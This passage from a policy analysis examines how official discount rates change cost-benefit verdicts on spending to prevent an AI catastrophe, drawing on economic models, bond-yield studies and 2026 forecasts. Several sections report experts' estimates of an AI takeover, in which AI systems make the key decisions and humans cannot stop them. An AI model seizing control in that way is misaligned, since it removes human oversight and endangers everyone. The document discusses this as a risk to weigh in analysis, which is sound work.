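A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the risk arrives, so Jones reduces the 180 years to 135. He gives no weight to future generations in the baseline.

The society should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. If x is the share of GDP it spends each year, that happens when:

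e^(ax) = a × m × D × L × (1 − x)^2

Here *a* measures how effective spending is (6.93 in the baseline), *m* is the removable risk (0.005), *D* is the discount factor (0.904) and *L* is the value of remaining life (135). The left side grows with *x* because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The last term on the right shrinks as *x* grows because people who have already given up a lot of consumption miss the next dollar more.

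In Jones's baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. With an initial risk of 0.5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of them, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If he gives some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline amount rises to 29.5 percent.

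These shares look much too high for the inputs. Giving up 15.8 percent of $56,000 for ten years costs each person about $88,000. This lowers their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $25,000 if 30 years of remaining life are worth $7.5 million. The problem seems to be that the equation compares the value of a whole remaining life with one year of spending, although people pay in all ten years. Jones does spread the cost over the years in his introduction. Counting all ten years divides the right side of the equation by ten, so the first dollar spent returns only 42 cents and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

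The published shares would be correct if the risk were ten times as large. When every year of spending is counted, the share is 15.8 percent of GDP for a 10 percent risk of extinction and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

The case for Shulman and Thornley's package still holds after this correction, because they expect each dollar to reduce risk far more than Jones does. Their $400 billion is about 1.4 percent of one year's US GDP. On Jones's baseline inputs, that much spending would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the 0.1 points they assume. Their 0.1-point estimate also covers pandemics and nuclear war, and the first research projects in a neglected field might achieve much more than Jones's smooth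 curve implies. But neither estimate comes from data, and the 20-fold difference between them is far larger than the effect of any official discount rate on a benefit ten years away.

### The model at federal discount rates

Jones's factor of 0.904 is equivalent to a discount rate of about 1 percent. The next table replaces it with the federal factors for a ten-year delay and keeps the rest of his equation unchanged. The first column of results reproduces his published figures, and the other three are new calculations using his model. For the reason just given, the risks in the first two rows should probably be 10 percent and 5 percent.

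| Case | Jones's factor (0.90) | 2 percent (0.82) | 3 percent (0.74) | 7 percent (0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 percent risk | 15.8 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 9.6 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 0 |

*Best share of GDP to spend each year, in percent.*

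Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent reduces the best level of spending by about a third in the baseline and by about three-quarters with half the risk. In the last two rows, a society that discounts at 2 percent should spend nearly 5 percent of its GDP on safety, and one that discounts at 7 percent should spend nothing.

The discount factor shrinks the benefit by the same proportion in every row, but the rows differ in how far the benefit exceeds the cost before discounting. In the baseline, the first dollar returns $3.84 at 2 percent and $2.38 at 7 percent, so it is worth spending at both rates. When spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the first dollar returns $1.54 at 2 percent but 95 cents at 7 percent, which is less than the dollar spent.

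The figures in the federal columns are somewhat low. They discount the benefit in year ten but not the spending in the years before it, and they apply a rate meant for money to something Jones measures in wellbeing.

### Discounting wellbeing and discounting money

Ramsey's equation gives the discount rate on money as δ + γg. The first term, δ, is impatience, a discount on wellbeing itself. The second is growth, g, multiplied by the curvature, γ, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Jones's yearly factor of 0.99 covers only the first term, implying a δ of about 1 percent. He sets γ at 2, so the discount rate on money would be 3 percent if consumption grew by 1 percent a year, and 7 percent if it grew by 3 percent.

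An analyst who includes the second term also has to update the dollar value of a life. Suppose consumption grows by 1 percent a year for ten years. People are then 10.5 percent richer, and with γ at 2, an extra dollar is worth 82 percent as much to them, so they would give up about 22 percent more dollars for the same reduction in risk. Discounting at 3 percent multiplies the benefit by 0.74 and the higher value of life multiplies it by 1.22, for a combined factor of 0.91, which is almost exactly Jones's original figure.

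The rerun makes the first adjustment but not the second, as an agency would if it combined today's value of a statistical life (VSL) with a federal discount rate. If Jones's view of wellbeing is right, his column is the most accurate of the four at any growth rate.

### What growth does to the standard case

Jones's model implies that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises faster than income. A more cautious assumption is that the two grow at the same rate. If both grow by 2 percent a year in real terms, that growth cancels out a 2 percent discount rate, and preventing a death in 2050 has the same present value as preventing one this year.

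The table applies this to Shulman and Thornley's standard case.

| | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value, constant VSL | $1.04 trillion | $945 billion | $646 billion |
| Present value, VSL growing 2 percent a year | $1.27 trillion | $1.15 trillion | $787 billion |
| Break-even delay, constant VSL | 58 years | 39 years | 17 years |
| Break-even delay, VSL growing 2 percent a year | No limit | 118 years | 24 years |

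The growing VSL raises every present value by 22 percent, so the result at 2 percent is still 1.6 times the result at 7 percent. It has a much larger effect on how long the benefit can be delayed with the package still covering its cost. At 3 percent, that delay can be more than a century. At 7 percent, the growing VSL adds seven years, which would matter to someone who expects the danger around 2045.

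Growth of 2 percent is close to ordinary experience, but many people who worry about an AI catastrophe also expect AI to make growth much faster. In that case, it is a serious mistake to adjust only the discount rate or only the VSL. With no impatience and γ at 1, growth of 10 percent a year means a 10 percent discount rate. A $1.27 trillion benefit in year 10 is then worth $490 billion if the VSL stays constant, and the full $1.27 trillion if the VSL grows with income. With a higher γ, the discount rate exceeds income growth, so a VSL that only grew with income would no longer fully offset discounting.

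### Whether to build the technology at all

Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should allow it. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In their model, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover. A takeover raises growth to 30 percent in their main example if the AI shares human goals, and kills everyone at once if it doesn't.

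With a discount rate of 3 percent and a γ of 1.5, the planner goes ahead only if the probability of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The next table shows how that limit varies with the discount rate and γ.

| Curvature γ | Discount rate 1 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 percent | 45 percent | 34 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.22 percent | 0.28 percent | 0.28 percent |
| 2 | 0.0007 percent | 0.0012 percent | 0.0013 percent |

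*Highest probability of immediate extinction that the planner would accept.*

The curvature of utility, γ, affects the planner's choice far more than the discount rate does. At a γ of 1.5, raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent makes no difference. At a γ of 1, a higher rate makes the planner more cautious, because the deaths would come immediately and the riches later. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people already are, so the planner will gamble for enormous wealth. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people today are already close to it.

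The acceptable risk also depends on an input that gets little attention, which is how far consumption exceeds the minimum needed to survive. Working backward from Growiec and Prettner's results gives a multiple of about 47,000 for people today, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. If the multiple were 47, so that survival cost $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk at a 3 percent discount rate would rise from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent. The discount rate would still matter little, since the acceptable risk would be about 7 percent at a 1 percent rate and 9 percent at a 5 percent rate. Growiec and Prettner advise caution about their results because economists estimate γ from how individuals handle money, and nobody knows whether it describes how humanity should treat extinction.

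They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the danger. With γ at 1 and 30 percent growth, avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87 percent of consumption at a 3 percent discount rate and 81 percent at 5 percent. The value of avoiding certain extinction in 100 years depends much more on the rate, falling from 92 percent of consumption at 3 percent to 27 percent at 5 percent.

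These percentages are a poor guide to what governments should spend now. An economy growing 30 percent a year makes up for an 87 percent cut in consumption in about eight years, so the planner is mostly giving up wealth that nobody has yet. The 3 percent rate equals the lower rate in Circular A-4 only by coincidence, since it discounts wellbeing rather than money. Under Ramsey's equation with γ at 1.5, it corresponds to a discount rate on money of 5.6 percent with ordinary growth and 48 percent with 30 percent growth.

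### What bond yields would show if investors expected transformative AI

OMB has based its lower discount rate on government bond yields, which depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates whether people expect it to make them much richer or to kill them. In either case they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

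In Ramsey's equation, faster growth raises g, and a risk of extinction raises δ because it acts like extra impatience. If δ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. Using data from inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for dozens of countries, Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

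The prediction is firmer for doom than for growth, because they identify several ways in which growth could fail to raise rates. New products might keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever, or people might care only about being richer than their neighbors. Uncertainty also pulls rates down, since people save more when the future could turn out badly:

interest rate = δ + γg − γ²v/2

Here v is the variance of growth. When γ is 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the interest rate by 0.5 points, and a standard deviation of 50 points lowers it by 12.5. A technology that might bring either abundance or mass unemployment could therefore raise average growth a great deal while raising interest rates much less.

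Actual rates are far below 31 percent. In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. OMB's 30-year rate for 2026 is still 2.0 percent.

More recent evidence points the opposite way from the simple prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

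In the standard model, falling yields mean that investors expected slower growth in consumption or thought an extreme outcome had become less likely. Either would be an odd reaction to unexpectedly good AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI might go mainly to wealthy people, who save a lot of their income and buy safe bonds, or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They can't tell from their data which is right. An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which households differ, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

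Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, examine why the US natural rate, meaning the short-term real interest rate once temporary shocks have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its movements in the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so this news does not explain the rise. Their method would miss any change in investors' views about AI between releases.

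Federal Reserve officials also disagree about the direction of interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor, raised his long-run rate estimate modestly because he expects higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

So far the amounts are small for a regulator. Lowering the discount rate from 2 percent to 1.9 percent raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by 1 percent, and raising the rate from 2 percent to 3 percent lowers it by 9 percent.

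### What a higher yield would do to an official rate

Suppose investors came to expect growth of 30 percent, and real yields rose to 31 percent. OMB's 2023 method averaged yields over 30 years, so three years at 31 percent and 27 at 2 percent would give a rate of 4.9 percent. The long average would keep most of the jump out of agencies' discount rate for a while, but that rate would match neither the old yields nor the new ones.

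An agency that adopted the full 31 percent rate and kept its VSL constant would value the benefit in the standard case at $85 billion, far below the package's cost. If it instead let the VSL grow with incomes by 30 percent a year, it would value the benefit at $1.18 trillion. The 31 percent rate would be correct for a bond that pays a fixed number of dollars to people who are already rich, but those people would also pay far more to stay alive.

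Copying market rates causes a different error when investors fear extinction. If they see a 1 percent chance each year that everyone will die, they want roughly an extra percentage point of interest because they may not be alive to collect, so a 2 percent yield becomes 3 percent. An agency that used this rate would reduce its estimate of the standard case from $1.04 trillion to $945 billion, and preventing a catastrophe would look less valuable because a catastrophe had become more likely. The 0.1-point cut in risk is already a cut in the overall probability, so discounting it again for the chance of extinction counts the same danger twice. If the program worked, it would also reduce the fear that had raised the rate.

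An agency could correct for this by subtracting the part of the yield that reflects extinction risk, but no one can observe that part directly. Andrews and Farboodi could not separate it from expected growth even with daily prices for bonds of many maturities. The restored rates of 3 and 7 percent avoid the problem because OMB does not update them when yields move, but this means they also would not reflect a lasting change in how people value the future.

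## 2026 forecasts: how the date of a catastrophe limits the effect of the rate

How much the discount rate matters for AI rules depends on when a catastrophe might happen. In 2026, forecasters gave dates ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. Most of these dates are for the arrival of advanced AI, though, and a catastrophe could come soon after that, decades later or not at all.

### Dates for advanced AI

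The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports an April and May survey of a large panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records at predicting events). The panel forecast the arrival of an AI system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and 75 percent on 2065 or earlier.

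These medians leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance would move the experts' median to the late 2050s. But the panel's dates may also be too late. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

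Forecasts from November give much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo had previously expected this soonest, and even he had given only a 50 percent chance of it before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by 2027.

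Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a discussion that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will speed up its own development enormously within three years, using roughly the existing computing power and data. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

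If a catastrophe came as soon as the AI did, the choice among these dates would greatly change the effect of the discount rate. Lowering the rate from 7 percent to 2 percent raises the value of preventing deaths in 2027 by only 5 percent, but makes preventing them in 2050 worth 3.2 times as much.

But the interval between the two events is not fixed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things that people mean by AI timelines, including the date when AI reaches some level of ability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. An agency needs two of these dates, because it has to act before the point of no return but discounts the benefit from the year in which people would have died.

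### Dates for a catastrophe

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, began a series of lectures in Toronto in November by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

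A few days later, in an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also said that, without a slowdown, the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

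Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or shortly after a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it. Kokotajlo also distinguishes losing control from dying. He expects humans to lose control within a couple of years if there is no slowdown, but he doesn't expect everyone to be dead by then.

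The distinction between an AI takeover and mass death matters for an agency because the value of a statistical life (VSL) covers deaths and not the loss of self-government. If half of all takeovers killed most of humanity, a 50 percent chance of takeover would mean a 25 percent chance of the catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley use in their calculation. The agency would have to describe the harm from the other takeovers in words.

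In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts directly about deaths. It has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models, and reports the median of four leading ones. The next table gives both sets of answers, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Probability of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, experts | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
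| Caused by AI, AI models | 0.47 percent | 6 percent | 12.3 percent |
| From any cause, experts | Not given | 4.2 percent | 10 percent |
| From any cause, AI models | 1.1 percent | 8.5 percent | 19 percent |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the threshold in these questions is the death of about 10 percent of the world's population. Shulman and Thornley's threshold is the death of 5 billion people, more than half the population. The experts' 4.2 percent by 2050 works out at about 1.8 percent per decade, almost the same as the 1.85 percent that Shulman and Thornley use. The experts would presumably give a lower figure for the death of 5 billion people, so Shulman and Thornley's estimate looks somewhat high by this standard.

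Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But a catastrophic outcome in that survey could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so those percentages can't be used in the standard case.

The head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote in September that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that figures like this sound scientific but have no data behind them. The essay also changes the date, restating "within the next decade" as "by 2030" a few lines later. Shendruk's objection applies to the low figures as well. The four models' forecasts in the table range from 1.5 to 7.5 percent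 for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. An AI model has matched superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark, but no benchmark can test forecasts of a disaster that has never happened.

### Spreading the risk over a window

The standard case puts the whole benefit in year 10. None of these forecasters claims to know the year, so it is more realistic to spread the benefit over a period. The calculation works like this:

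1. Choose a window of T years, and suppose a program lowers the total risk over that window by a fixed amount, such as 0.1 percentage points.
2. Assign an equal share of that reduction to each year.
3. Work out the discount factor for each year.
4. Average the factors, and multiply the undiscounted benefit by the average.

For a three-year window, the factors at a 2 percent discount rate are 0.980, 0.961 and 0.942, with an average of 0.961. At 7 percent they are 0.935, 0.873 and 0.816, with an average of 0.875. Dividing 0.961 by 0.875 gives 1.1, so the benefit is worth 1.1 times as much at the lower rate. The formula for a window of any length is:

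average factor = [1 − 1/(1 + r)^T] / (r × T)

| Window | Average factor at 2 percent | At 3 percent | At 7 percent | 2 percent result divided by 7 percent result | Same ratio if the whole benefit comes in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 years | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 years | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 3.0 | 120 |

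Spreading the risk evenly over a century greatly reduces the effect of the discount rate, because a tenth of the benefit arrives in the first decade and accounts for about half of the present value at 7 percent. For an evenly spread risk, the ratio of the present value at 2 percent to the present value at 7 percent can't exceed 3.5 (7 divided by 2), however long the window.

Someone who expects the danger within three years, as Christiano does, therefore has little reason to care which official discount rate an agency uses. Even if all of the danger came at the end of the third year, the ratio would be only 1.2. The choice between the two rates now in force matters even less, since a benefit over a ten-year window is worth 1.2 times as much at 3 percent as at 7 percent.

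### The discount rate compared with the other inputs

In the standard case, spreading the benefit evenly over the decade raises its present value at 7 percent from $646 billion to $892 billion. The next table starts from that figure and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Less favorable value | More favorable value | Present value of the benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 7 percent | 2 percent | $892 billion to $1.14 trillion | 1.3 |
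| VSL | $7 million | $16.5 million | $892 billion to $2.10 trillion | 2.4 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years | 0.8 percent | 10 percent | $714 billion to $8.9 trillion | 12.5 |
| Cut in risk that $400 billion buys | 0.005 points | 0.5 points | $45 billion to $4.5 trillion | 100 |

The VSL figures are the ends of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, as Shulman and Thornley report. At least for a danger in the next ten years, an agency can change the result more by choosing a different VSL within that range than OMB ever has by changing the discount rate.

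The third row assumes that the program prevents the same share of AI catastrophes whatever their probability. That share is about one in ten, which is what the program would prevent under Ord's estimate for the decade if the whole 0.1-point cut came from AI. The lower probability is the expert panel's 0.3 percent for the years to 2030 plus six-twentieths of the increase between 2030 and 2050. The higher one is the Anthropic researcher's. Christiano's coin-flip estimate would widen the range to about 60, even before allowing for his shorter window, though part of that gap is because he was talking about takeover and the panel about deaths.

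The last row has the widest range and the least evidence. Its upper value is Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, and its lower value is what the same spending achieves under Jones's baseline inputs. Jones acknowledges how little anyone knows about the effect of spending. In his simulations, spending a full year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99 percent of the risk that money can remove. The first dollar has 58 times as much effect if a year's GDP removes 95 percent of that risk as it does if it removes 5 percent. He also lets the share of the total risk that money can remove range from zero to 100 percent.

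The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets three official discount rates against the most extreme opinions on everything else, but the ranking stays the same with much narrower ranges. The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 differ by a factor of 5, even though all four were given the same question. Shulman and Thornley's two estimates of the cut in risk also differ by a factor of 5.

A better objection is that a discount rate that is too high reduces every distant benefit in every agency's analysis, and no agency can avoid this by doing better research. Analysts' guesses at probabilities, by contrast, will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. OMB therefore has good reason to get the rate right, even though doing so would settle few arguments about AI.

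### If the danger comes later

These results depend on short timelines. If the expert panel is right that AI able to outperform top professionals is most likely to arrive around 2050, and any catastrophe would come at the same time, the benefit in the standard case is worth $790 billion at a 2 percent discount rate, $625 billion at 3 percent and $250 billion at 7 percent. The package costs $400 billion, so it passes at 2 and 3 percent but fails at 7 percent.

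The panel's forecasts of catastrophe lead to a similar result. Of the 5 percent risk by 2100, 6 percent falls before the end of 2030, 34 percent between 2031 and 2050, and 60 percent after that. If the benefit follows the same pattern, and is spread evenly within each period, its present value is $697 billion at 2 percent and $281 billion at 7 percent. The ratio is 2.5, slightly more than the range for the VSL. The AI models' forecasts give a ratio of 2.4. (The declining rates in OMB's 2023 schedule would have made little difference, because they started only in 2080.)

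Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by assuming that the whole 0.1-point cut happens within ten years. If the most dangerous period for AI starts later than that, benefits within the decade are still discounted for only a few years, but there is less risk to remove. On the panel's figures, a program aimed only at AI would have to eliminate about one eighth of the decade's AI catastrophe risk to achieve the full cut.

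If the danger is later, the government could also spend the money later. The program's discounted return depends on the time between the cost and the benefit. If the government waited until 2040 to spend $400 billion on preventing a catastrophe in 2050, the program would return $1.60 per dollar at 7 percent, the same as in the original standard case.

Waiting is risky because nobody knows which forecast is right. A government that planned for 2050 would have nothing ready if Christiano turned out to be correct. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than we may have, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Some early spending is therefore hard to avoid, and if the danger comes late, the discount rate will greatly affect the estimated value of that spending.

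Deaths could also come long after the events that made them unavoidable. If AI systems took control in year 3 but most people died in year 23, an agency would discount the benefit of prevention over 23 years. That benefit would be worth three times as much at 2 percent as at 7 percent, even though the government had only three years to act.

### If the danger doesn't go away

Jones's assumption that people face the danger only once may be too optimistic, since developers will keep building new systems, and each could be dangerous.

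The discount rate matters more when a danger continues and a single program provides lasting protection. Suppose $400 billion spent now lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points in every year for a century. The first ten years would match the standard case. Over the full century, the benefit would be worth $5.5 trillion at 2 percent and $1.8 trillion at 7 percent. The benefit far exceeds the program's cost at both rates, but it might not if the program were more expensive.

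The effect is very different if a program only postpones the catastrophe. For example, the package might cut the risk by 0.1 points in year 5 but leave it 0.1 points higher in year 25. At 7 percent, the deaths avoided in year 5 are worth $906 billion and the additional deaths in year 25 cost $234 billion, for a gain of $672 billion. At 2 percent, the figures are $1,151 billion and $774 billion, for a gain of $376 billion. The package now passes at 7 percent and fails at 2 percent because the higher rate discounts the later deaths more heavily.

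This result is a reason to doubt the method. The calculation counts deaths and ignores how long people live before they die, so without discounting it would give the postponement no value, even though hundreds of millions of Americans would live another 20 years in the scenarios where the postponement made a difference. An agency that expects a program only to delay a catastrophe, which is probably the most that some AI rules could do, would do better to count years of life.

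### Programs close to break-even

If the benefit in the standard case is spread over 20 years, its present value is $1.04 trillion at a 2 percent discount rate and $673 billion at 7 percent. A program that cost $800 billion would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 2 percent but fail at 7 percent.

Suppose that experts' estimates of the cut $400 billion can achieve run from 0.005 to 0.5 points and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 0.005 and 0.05 as between 0.05 and 0.5. For a ten-year window, the package breaks even at a cut of 0.035 points with a 2 percent discount rate and 0.045 points with a 7 percent rate. Only about 5 percent of the experts would have estimates between those two numbers, so the choice of rate would change the verdict only for them. That share rises to about 9 percent for a 20-year window and 24 percent for a 100-year window.

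The discount rate has a more consistent effect on how large a program should be. Spending should stop where the last dollar returns only a dollar, so the last part of a well-designed program is always close to break-even. If the return on an extra dollar halves every time the budget doubles, the best budget is 1.3 times as large at 2 percent as at 7 percent for a danger spread over ten years, and 1.5 times as large for one spread over 20 years.

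## Cases in which the discount rate still decides the result

The discount rate matters much more when costs or benefits continue long after the danger has passed. A higher rate can also make a safety rule look better, which is the reverse of its usual effect.

### A permanent rule against a temporary danger

Suppose a federal rule makes AI developers spend $30 billion a year on testing and security. As in the standard case, the rule cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit worth $1.27 trillion in year 10. The danger then passes, but the rule and the spending continue forever. The present value of the cost is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, as in the federal ledger.

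| | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of the cost | $1.5 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $429 billion |
| Present value of the benefit | $1.04 trillion | $945 billion | $646 billion |
| Result | Loss of $458 billion | Loss of $55 billion | Gain of $217 billion |

The rule fails at 2 and 3 percent and passes at 7 percent. Developers who opposed it would cite the results at the lower rates, and safety advocates would defend the 7 percent rate, which they usually dislike.

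The reversal happens because most of the cost comes later than the benefit. The rule prevents nothing after year 10, but payments after that year make up 82 percent of the cost's present value at a 2 percent discount rate and 51 percent at 7 percent. Raising the rate from 2 to 7 percent therefore reduces the present value of the cost by 71 percent and that of the benefit by only 38 percent.

In billions of dollars, the cost equals the benefit when:

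30 / r = 1,270 / (1 + r)^10

The rule's costs and benefits are equal at a discount rate of about 3.25 percent, where each comes to roughly $923 billion. They are equal again near 28 percent, because at very high rates the payments in the first ten years outweigh a benefit that is ten years away. The rule passes at any rate between these two.

Economists call a crossing point like this an internal rate of return. Investors often accept a project if its internal rate of return is above their discount rate, but that test would give the wrong answer here, because at 2 percent both crossing points are above the discount rate and the rule's discounted costs still exceed its discounted benefits. In its 1992 guidance on federal programs, OMB encourages analysts to report the internal rate of return, but only as a supplement to the difference between discounted benefits and costs.

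OIRA writes in its accounting guidance for Order 14192 that the benefits of a particular rule never come substantially before its costs. That holds if costs are dated from when they start, but in this example more than half of the cost comes after the benefit at every official discount rate.

The loss at low rates would be larger if the cost grew along with the AI industry. If it grew 1 percent a year, its present value would be $3 trillion at a 2 percent discount rate, $1.5 trillion at 3 percent and $500 billion at 7 percent, so the rule would still pass a benefit-cost test only at 7 percent.

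### If the rule ends, or keeps working

An expiry date removes most of the problem.

| How long the rule lasts | Cost at 2 percent | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $269 billion | $256 billion | $211 billion |
| 30 years | $672 billion | $588 billion | $372 billion |
| 60 years | $1.04 trillion | $830 billion | $421 billion |
| Forever | $1.5 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $429 billion |
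| *Benefit, for comparison* | *$1.04 trillion* | *$945 billion* | *$646 billion* |

The benefit of a rule that lasts 30 years exceeds its cost at all three rates. For a longer rule, the cost overtakes the benefit after a little under 60 years at 2 percent and after about 98 years at 3 percent. The discount rate therefore changes the result only if the rule outlasts the danger by about half a century. Few testing standards written for today's AI systems would still make sense in the 2080s, although the federal government presumes that rules are permanent when it tallies regulatory costs.

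The result also changes if the danger lasts as long as the rule. If each year's spending lowers that year's risk of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, the rule produces $127 billion in benefits a year at a cost of $30 billion, a return of about $4.20 per dollar at any discount rate. It breaks even if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about 1 in 42,000 each year.

An agency should therefore be suspicious of an analysis that treats a rule's costs as permanent and the danger as temporary. Such an analysis is sometimes accurate, for instance if the rule permanently prevents the use of a profitable AI design that later research would have made safe. More often, the agency could repeal the rule once the danger had passed, and an analysis that ignores this overstates the cost.

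### Rules that delay AI's gains

A rule that slowed AI could have a permanent cost even if it lasted only a year. Suppose AI would raise economic growth by one percentage point, and the rule delays this increase by a year. After the delay, growth is the same as it would have been without the rule, but the economy stays about 1 percent smaller. At the US economy's current size, that is about $290 billion a year.

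If the loss stays at $290 billion a year, its present value is $14.5 trillion at 2 percent, $9.7 trillion at 3 percent and $4.1 trillion at 7 percent. To justify that loss, the rule would have to cut the risk of a catastrophe in year 10 by 1.4 percentage points at 2 percent, 1.0 at 3 percent or 0.64 at 7 percent, all much more than the 0.1 points in the standard case. But if the economy caught up after a year, the total loss would be about $290 billion, and a cut of 0.1 points would be enough to justify it at every official rate. Whether economies catch up after such delays, which economists dispute, matters more here than the choice of rate.

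Delays to medicine can produce the same reversal without a permanent cost. Suppose AI would bring a treatment in year 15 that saves 220,000 Americans a year, and a safety rule delays the treatment by one year. At $7 million per death, the delay costs $1.54 trillion in year 15. The present value of that cost is $1.14 trillion at 2 percent, $988 billion at 3 percent and $558 billion at 7 percent. With the same benefit as in the standard case, the rule again fails at 2 and 3 percent and passes at 7 percent. The delay causes more deaths than the rule prevents, but those deaths occur five years later. If the treatment had been due in year 10, the rule would have failed at every rate.

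In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines a much larger medical gain. He asks when people alive today would want someone to launch a superintelligent AI that could cure aging. In his model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it, but a failed launch kills everyone. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, while people continue to die of ordinary causes.

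Without discounting, launching at once gives people a longer expected life than never launching, as long as the chance of failure is below 97 percent. Applying the official discount rates to years of life lowers that limit to 54 percent at a 2 percent rate, 44 percent at a 3 percent rate and 26 percent at a 7 percent rate. The extra centuries count for less at higher rates, so people have less reason to risk the years they already expect.

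People could also launch later. The next table uses Bostrom's equations for a case in which a launch today has a 50 percent chance of failure and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| | No discounting | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
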